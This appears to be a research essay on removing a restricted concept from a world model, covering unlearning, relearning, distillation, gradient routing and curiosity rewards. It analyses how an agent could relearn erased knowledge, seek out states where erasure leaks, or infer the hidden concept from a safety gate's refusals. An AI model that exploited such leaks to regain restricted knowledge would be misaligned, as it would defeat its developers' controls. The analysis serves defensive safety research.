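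With all three unlearning methods, training on the questions in the same form restored more of the forgotten names than training on the questions about the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, a few updates on the same-form questions restored names, while many updates on the questions about the forgotten authors restored none, even though those questions contained the forgotten names.

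Yoon and colleagues found a plausible reason in the model's answers. Unlearning had suppressed the standard wording, "The full name of the author is", more than the name that follows it. Training on answers with the same wording restored that wording and, with it, the name. When they paraphrased the questions to be forgotten in many ways before unlearning, 50 steps of unlearning were enough to prevent any recovery in the same test. A combined measure of how well the model remembered the other authors also rose, from 0.16 to 0.31.

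Their explanation of the BLUR results is less well supported. They measured similarity by counting the character edits needed to turn one sentence into another, and the three sets for each subject had similar scores. The scores for hazardous science ranged only from 0.18 to 0.22.

In a world model, the closest counterpart to the form of a question may be the experimental procedure. When an agent heats and scans permitted samples, its actions and readings follow the same form as they would for restricted ones, so training on the permitted experiments could restore predictions about the restricted ones. This is an extrapolation, but it suggests erasing with data from many procedures, and testing for relearning by training on permitted experiments that use the same procedures as the restricted ones.

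### An earlier test based on independent facts

Deeb and Roger's 2024 experiments helped establish that unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it. For Deeb and Roger, removing the answer Y to a question requires the mutual information I(θ; Y) to be zero, where θ is the model's weights after unlearning. This means that the weights would have been the same if the answer had been different, apart from the randomness of training.

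One study tested whether unlearned facts remain in a model's weights, using a design that needed no control. It collected facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 unlearn all of them. It then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Because the facts were independent, retraining couldn't have taught the model the held-out answers, so any accuracy above chance must have come from information still in the weights.

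For knowledge from the model's original training, retraining the unlearned model brought its accuracy to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. This was true of all three unlearning methods, at settings that reduced accuracy on other tasks by no more than 5%. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing alone would count as partial recovery. If there were four options and the original model scored 80%, guessing would count as 31% recovery.

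The results were different for invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had first taught the model by fine-tuning. With two of the three methods, recovery was below 35%. They also retrained a model that had never learned the birthdays, and its accuracy on the held-out ones was at most 31.2%, so the two methods may have removed nearly everything the original model had learned about the birthdays.

Knowledge that developers add late therefore seems easier to remove. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in models that process both images and text. Under identical unlearning settings, accuracy on invented faces and landmarks collapsed in the first epoch, while accuracy on real ones fell much more slowly. An experimenter who plants c in a finished world model and then removes it would probably overestimate how easily a c learned during the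 main training can be removed.

The independent-facts test doesn't suit the laboratory, because c is a regularity rather than a list of unrelated facts. If heating raises the density of every +1 sample, a model can learn this from some samples and apply it to the others, so correct predictions on held-out samples wouldn't prove that the knowledge had survived erasure. Deeb and Roger acknowledge the same limit for skills such as programming. The never-trained control is the better test for regularities like c.

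### What carries over to world models

None of these experiments used a world model. The general mechanism probably applies to world models too, because it depends on gradient training and on features that remain in the weights, and world models have both. The recovery times and percentages would probably be different.

A world model may be more prone to relearning than the language models in these tests. A researcher had to choose the new training data for the language models, whereas a world model trains on readings that depend on c as part of its normal operation, and using those readings lowers its prediction loss. With both methods that edited the original weights, Kodama and colleagues' networks recovered faster from data that included the target clause than from other clauses alone.

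It is also unknown how the recurrent state affects relearning. The state could speed up recovery by combining weak evidence over many steps, but an edit to the recurrent connections might disrupt the model's memory enough to slow all learning.

He and Zhang's experiments would be a good starting point for a test, because they already include models that never trained on the trigger or the heavier robot. Someone could train the edited model and one of these models on the same recordings of the heavier robot and compare how many training steps each takes to learn it.

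### Keeping the adversary or the projection active

The simplest way to counter relearning is to keep erasing the concept for as long as the encoder trains. This means refitting a projection as the encoder changes, or training an adversary alongside the encoder.

None of the relearning studies above tested what happens when training continues. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* provides the closest evidence, finding that LEACE makes features harder to learn but not unlearnable. Repeatedly refitting a linear eraser would keep blocking linear traces of c, but the prediction loss would still favor encoding c in any nonlinear form that the rest of the model can use, such as the size of a coordinate whose sign is random.

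Both methods are harder to apply when an agent gathers its own observations, because the new samples must be labelled promptly. If the labels arrive a week late, the model can learn from unlabelled data during that week.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can also keep the knowledge out of the training data from the beginning. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) takes this approach with language models whose weights anyone can download, and argues that filtering the pretraining data builds in safeguards that resist tampering. Lee and colleagues' controls were also trained on filtered data, and they relearned the removed material more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning.

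Filtering the pretraining data should leave the model with almost no head start in learning the restricted concept later. But Lee and colleagues describe accurate filtering of a full pretraining dataset as impractical, and a filter applied once doesn't cover what an agent observes later. The laboratory would need to filter every new reading before the world model trains on it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent tests 1,000 samples a day, half of them with c = +1, and such a filter catches 99% of those. Five +1 samples a day still reach the training data. A never-trained model that needs 2,000 of them to learn how they behave would take 400 days. A model that has kept enough from earlier training to need 90% fewer would take 40 days. Filtering new data therefore delays learning much longer when the model has kept nothing from before. These estimates assume that the agent doesn't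 return more often to the samples that slip through.

### Distilling into a fresh network

Lee and colleagues' main proposal is to unlearn first and then train a new network to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The new network learns the abilities those outputs still demonstrate, but most of the knowledge that remained hidden in the old weights doesn't transfer. In both the Korean and arithmetic settings, models distilled this way relearned much more slowly than models that were only unlearned, and in some cases almost as slowly as the control.

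How well the distilled model resists relearning depends on how well unlearning worked in the teacher. In the arithmetic setting, one unlearning method left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. The model distilled from this teacher was less robust than the one distilled from a better teacher, which scored 80% and 1.3% on the same tasks.

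Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. If θ is the unlearned model's weights and N is random noise, the damaged weights are

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where α sets how much of the old network to replace and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the network is completely random. The damaged network then trains to match the outputs of the unlearned one. Larger values of α gave more resistance to relearning but took longer to repair. For Korean, α = 0.2 already helped noticeably, whereas arithmetic needed about 0.55. At the strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computation.

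The gains were less clear on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge with a larger model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. The model relearned more slowly, but it scored 4.88% lower on a test of general knowledge, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they used too little data to repair the model, only 0.015% of the amount used in its original training.

For a world model, the student would have to learn from the teacher's predictions and not from the instrument readings. If its loss also included the error on real readings, it would learn c during distillation. It also learns c once it is back in use and trains on the agent's observations. At best, distillation would make it learn c as slowly as a new model. The designer could distil again at intervals, but each round would need another unlearning step and more computation.

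### Confining the concept to removable parameters

*Gradient Routing* (2024) controls which parts of a network learn from each training example by multiplying the example's gradients by a mask. Most masks are binary, so a gradient usually either passes through unchanged or stops. A blocked part of the network still computes its output as usual but doesn't learn from that example.

The laboratory's designer could reserve a block of parameters and let +1 samples update only that block. Deleting the block after training would remove whatever the model had learned from +1 samples. In principle, the remaining parameters would have no old features of c to reuse, because no +1 sample had updated them.

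Deciding what to route is difficult because the model also learns about density and how the instrument works from +1 samples, and deleting the block would remove that knowledge too. The remaining parameters may have learned to depend on the block's outputs, so the designer might have to repair the model after the deletion using only −1 samples. In a recurrent model, a +1 sample can also affect later states, which a mask would miss if it covered only the step when the agent scanned the sample.

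Once the block is gone, new +1 samples would update the rest of the network, as they would in any other model. To prevent this, the designer could add a new block, route every new +1 sample to it, and delete and replace it at regular intervals. This would again require a label for every sample. The world model would also contain knowledge of c between deletions, and a policy trained on its predictions could learn to use that knowledge.

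## What removal does to a curiosity reward

How quickly a world model relearns c depends on the data its agent collects, and a curious agent collects whatever data earns it reward. In *Learning to See through Action* (2026), for example, a world model's curiosity signal helps choose the experiences that train a robot's vision model. The wrong reward could fill the laboratory's training data with experiments that reveal c.

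### Rewarding prediction errors

One common curiosity reward is the model's error in predicting the next observation. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, computed this error on learned features instead of raw pixels:

rₜ = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(xₜ₊₁) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖².

Here φ(x) is the feature vector of observation x, φ̂ is the prediction made from the previous features and the action, and η sets the scale. The features are learned by training a network to infer the agent's action from the features before and after it. This training does not push φ to encode anything that neither affects the agent nor responds to it, such as leaves moving in a breeze.

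"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" tested a curiosity reward by replacing 40% of the agent's view of a 3D maze with white noise. The agent that predicted learned features still achieved a perfect score. A version that predicted pixels did much worse, although it had solved the same maze without noise.

Researchers have therefore already used features to limit what an agent is curious about. These features would probably keep c, though, because a loss for predicting actions can reward keeping it, as in the earlier reagent example.

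Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, warn that if features leave out important information, the agent may earn no reward for exploring some relevant part of its environment. A designer who erases c wants the agent to earn no reward for exploring c.

### The noisy television

Noise is harder to ignore when the agent can trigger it. Burda and colleagues put a television in a nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. The agent earned one reward for reaching a goal and another for prediction errors. The television drastically slowed learning, whether the agent used features like those of Pathak and colleagues or features from an untrained random network. After enough training, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

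Even a perfect model can't predict a random channel, so its prediction error never goes away. Burda and colleagues point out that a model that sees only part of its environment can have the same problem even when nothing is random. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) likewise lists missing information as a cause of prediction error, along with a lack of data, randomness and failed optimisation. Of these, only a lack of data is a good reason to explore. Erasing c from the latent state deliberately leaves the model with missing information.

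### Rewarding information gain

The other reward pays for what an observation is expected to teach the model. If w stands for the unknown parameters of the environment's dynamics and o for the embedding of an observation, the expected information gain is

I(oₜ₊₁; w | sₜ, aₜ) = H(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − H(oₜ₊₁ | w, sₜ, aₜ).

The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about what comes next, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew w. Once the agent knows that the television's channels are random, the two terms are equal and the gain is zero.

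Computing this exactly is impractical for large neural networks. In Plan2Explore, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, approximated it with an ensemble of K = 5 small predictors. Each predictor k takes the latent state and action and outputs a prediction μₖ of the next image embedding. The reward is their disagreement:

D(sₜ, aₜ) = Σₖ ‖μₖ − μ̄‖² / (K − 1),

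where μ̄ is their average prediction. If the five predictions are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the reward is 2.5. If all five are 3, it is zero. The predictors start from different weights and train on data in a different order, so they disagree about unfamiliar situations. With enough data they converge on the average outcome, even when individual outcomes are random. The formula doesn't contain the next observation, so the agent can plan towards disagreement in imagined rollouts.

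Sekar and colleagues gave every prediction the same fixed variance, so their reward reflects only what the agent can learn about the average outcome. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers ensembles whose members predict full probability distributions, for which the expected information gain equals the disagreement among those distributions.

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) compared prediction-error and disagreement rewards on handwritten digits in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. After many transitions, the prediction-error reward was still higher for the 1s, whereas the disagreement reward was almost zero for both.

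*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) measured how much noise harms exploration in a simple driving task. In one version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and returned a random observation. The table shows the share of the task's states that agents visited, averaged over five runs. The learning-progress method is the paper's own and rewards reductions in prediction error.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
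|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on action-related features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |

The ensemble performed much better than prediction error but still lost a third of its coverage. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper contrast in small grid worlds, using agents built on DreamerV2. With a noisy television present, the methods without an ensemble almost never solved the tasks, while Plan2Explore and the paper's own ensemble method solved them throughout training. The paper's method also reduces the reward for steps in an imagined rollout that would resolve the same uncertainty twice.

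None of these experiments computed a curiosity reward from an erased state. What follows is argument, based on calculations for the invented laboratory.

### Both rewards after erasure

Suppose the agent can heat a sample or weigh it. Heating gives the reading from the earlier example, u + 2c plus noise with a variance of 0.01. Weighing gives u plus noise with the same variance. If the latent state contains u but not c, the error for heating stays at 4.01, as calculated earlier, however long the model trains. The error for weighing falls to 0.01.

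The result also depends on whether the designer has removed c's effect from the reading that the model has to predict.

| Latent state contains | Model predicts | Final error for heating |
|---|---|---|
| u and c | the full reading | 0.01 |
| u and a guess at c that is right 80% of the time | the full reading | 2.57 |
| u | the full reading | 4.01 |
| u | the reading with half of c's effect removed | 1.01 |
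| u | the reading with all of c's effect removed | 0.01 |

With no erasure (first row), the agent would learn c and then stop seeking out heating. Erasing c only from the state (third row) is worse in this respect, because the prediction-error reward for heating stays 401 times the reward for weighing. The agent would keep returning to the restricted property because it can never learn it.

The designer therefore has to erase c from the prediction target as well. In the reward of Pathak and colleagues (2017), φ supplies both the predictor's input and its target, so one eraser applied to φ could remove c from both. In Plan2Explore, the ensemble takes the latent state as input but predicts an image embedding that the encoder computes earlier, so an eraser applied only to the latent state would leave c in the target.

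When the whole sequence of latent states and targets is independent of c, the agent can't earn anything by finding out c. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) pays an agent for reducing the entropy of its beliefs about particular hidden variables. If a designer paid for c in this way, the expected total over T steps would be

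H(c) − H(c | s₁, …, s_T) = I(c; s₁, …, s_T) = 0.

Because of cases like the coin-flip example, the independence has to hold for the sequence as a whole, together with the actions.

The distance between the heated reading and u is about 2 whether c is +1 or −1, so a latent that stores this distance is independent of c. The agent could still earn information gain by discovering that something shifts the readings by 2.

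### How quickly an ensemble loses interest

If the state contains no c but the target is the full reading, each predictor's estimate of the average reading has a variance of roughly 4.01/n after n heatings, so the disagreement is also about 4.01/n. For weighing, the disagreement is 0.01/n. Both fall toward zero as n grows, so the ensemble eventually stops rewarding noise.

But at the same n, the reward for heating is still 401 times the reward for weighing. If these were the only two tests, an agent that always chose the one with more disagreement would heat about 401 samples for each one it weighed. Rewards that shrink don't necessarily lose influence, because designers often rescale them during training, as Burda and colleagues did. The same imbalance between rewards may explain part of the ensemble's lost coverage in the driving task.

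Exact information gain avoids this problem. For Gaussian noise with a known variance, the gain from one more test after n tests is about ½ ln(1 + 1/n), regardless of the variance. An agent rewarded by this amount would eventually divide its time evenly. Joseph and colleagues add a noise allowance that damps small disagreements, but it is the same for all transitions, so it wouldn't specifically correct for heating.

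If the predictors output full distributions, they will learn that half the readings lie near u + 2 and half near u − 2. The reward stops once their distributions agree. By then the model has learned that a hidden property with two values affects heated samples, although it can't identify which value any sample has.

### Subtracting the error that remains

A prediction-error reward can also avoid the trap if the designer subtracts the error that training can't remove. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) does this with a second network, the critic, which learns to predict how much error will remain for each state and action. The reward is the current error minus the critic's estimate.

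The test used a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells showed a fixed pattern of 200 pixels, and the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The table gives the world model's final error on the fixed patterns, averaged over five runs.

| Exploration method | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Prediction error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Drop in error after one training step | 2.94 |
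| Random movement | 2.35 |

The agent with the critic spent 70.9% of its last 5,000 steps among the fixed patterns, compared with 42.6% for random movement. This is good evidence for the method in a very simple environment, but Bhaskara and Wang haven't tested it in larger ones.

They also note that the critic's estimate includes any error that this particular model can't reduce, even if a better model could. Erasing c causes this kind of error. If the critic learned that heating always leaves an error of 4.01, the reward for heating would average zero, but it would have to learn this from actual heatings. While its estimate is too low, the reward stays high and the agent keeps heating samples, which gives the critic the data to correct the estimate. In the grid world, the critic's estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the right value by step 400.

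Learning-progress rewards have a different weakness, which is that they reward the agent for relearning an erased concept. Hou and colleagues calculate the reward as the logarithm of the error before an update minus the logarithm of the error after it. If the encoder relearns c well enough to guess it correctly 80% of the time, the error falls from 4.01 to 2.57, and the agent receives a total reward of ln(4.01/2.57), or 0.44. If the model couldn't relearn c, the agent would receive nothing on average.

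### Leaks that pay

Imperfect erasure leaves a partial reward. If half of c's effect remains in the target, the final prediction error for heating is 1.01. Suppose the eraser removes all of the effect with one reagent but only half with another. The prediction-error reward is then 0.01 for the first reagent and 1.01 for the second, so the agent learns to use the second, where erasure is incomplete.

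An information-gain reward can do the same. In the earlier example, where 20% of states reveal c and the rest reveal nothing about it, a reward for learning c averages 0.2 bits per sample. A policy that maximises this reward will try to reach only the states that reveal c, where it earns 1 bit per sample and a probe is right every time. Training the policy therefore searches for states where the eraser failed, and the earlier leakage test would have to be repeated on the states the new policy visits.

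How long such a leak keeps producing reward depends on what the reward measures. A reward based on ensemble disagreement falls once the predictors have learned how +1 and −1 samples behave, whereas a reward for finding out the value of c in each sample would be available again with every new sample.

Prediction error can also push the agent the other way, toward situations where the latent state contains less information about c. When the target is the full reading, a leak into the state lowers the error from 4.01 to 2.57, which lowers the reward. A falling reward for heating could therefore mean that erasure is getting worse.

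The networks that compute the reward can also cause leaks. An ensemble predicting the full reading would do better if the latent state contained c, so its gradients could train the encoder to put c back. *InDRiVE* (2025), which uses latent disagreement to train a driving agent, stops the ensemble's gradients from reaching the world model so that they don't reshape the representation. Doing the same would be useful in the laboratory.

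### Can an agent avoid what it can't represent?

A designer might also want the agent to recognise restricted samples and leave them alone, but erasure prevents this. By the data-processing inequality, an agent whose latent state is independent of c treats +1 and −1 samples the same way. If it heats 1,000 samples and half have c = +1, it will heat about 500 restricted ones. It can avoid this only by heating nothing, which also rules out about 500 permitted experiments.

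This objection is decisive if heating a +1 sample is dangerous in itself. It matters much less if the designer only wants to keep the agent ignorant of c, since an agent can heat a restricted sample without learning anything from it. Even then, the designer has to store the raw readings somewhere safe, because a person or another program could analyse them.

### A gate that knows the concept

One reply to the objection is to put the concept in a separate gate, which would use the raw readings to determine c and then block certain actions or cancel certain rewards. The agent's own state would stay free of c. Whether this works depends on what the agent can infer from the gate's behaviour.

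Suppose the gate refuses to heat any +1 sample. The agent can then determine c with a single request to heat the sample, by noticing whether the gate refuses. Hiding the refusal message wouldn't help if the agent could see that the sample's temperature hadn't changed.

The designer could make refusals less informative by also refusing half of the −1 samples at random. A refusal would then imply a two-thirds chance that c = +1, and each request would reveal 0.31 bits on average. The random draw must happen only once for each sample. If it were repeated at every request, five refusals of the same sample would imply a 97% chance that c = +1. Refusing every request would reveal nothing, but it would end the permitted experiments.

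Refusals could even become a new noisy television, because an agent whose state is independent of c can't predict which samples the gate will refuse. If the gate refuses half of all requests, and the model codes a refusal as 1 and an acceptance as 0, its mean squared error is at least 0.25. That is 25 times the error for weighing, so a prediction-error reward would encourage the agent to keep making requests.

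Gating the reward avoids refusals. Suppose heating earns 1 if c = −1 and 0 if c = +1. The policy can't distinguish the samples, so the expected reward for heating is 0.5 for every sample and the agent doesn't learn to avoid the restricted ones. The reward now depends on c, so training a reward head like DreamerV3's pushes the state to encode c again. The head's squared error is 0.25 without c and zero with it. By the earlier formula, this raises the adversary weight needed for complete removal by 0.5.

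Ending the episode near a restricted sample has a similar problem. Burda and colleagues found that the end-of-episode signal can reveal the true reward in Atari games. In some of them, an agent rewarded only for each step it stays alive can get a high score, so they removed the signal from their curiosity experiments. In the laboratory, DreamerV3's continuation head would learn to predict these endings, which again rewards the model for keeping c.

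A gate could instead return a false reading. For every +1 sample, it would skip the heating and report u − 2 plus noise, which is what a −1 sample with the same density would give. The readings would then be independent of c, and the agent would have no refusals to learn from. But the world model would learn that all samples behave like −1 samples, and its plans would fail whenever the difference mattered. The gate would also have to keep later measurements consistent with a heating that never took place.

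A tester checking any of these designs should give the probe everything the agent receives from the gate, including refusals, rewards, delays and episode endings, over repeated requests for the same sample.

The gate is probably safest before the agent's first observation. A sorting machine could remove the +1 samples from the tray, so that the agent met only −1 samples and didn't have to recognise anything. The machine would still contain knowledge of c, and it could make mistakes. With the earlier filter, 500 permitted samples and 5 restricted ones get through each day. A model that predicts the average heated reading for each density would have a squared error of about 0.01 on the permitted samples and 15.7 on the restricted ones. If the agent can remember where it was surprised, a prediction-error reward gives it a strong reason to return to the five restricted samples.
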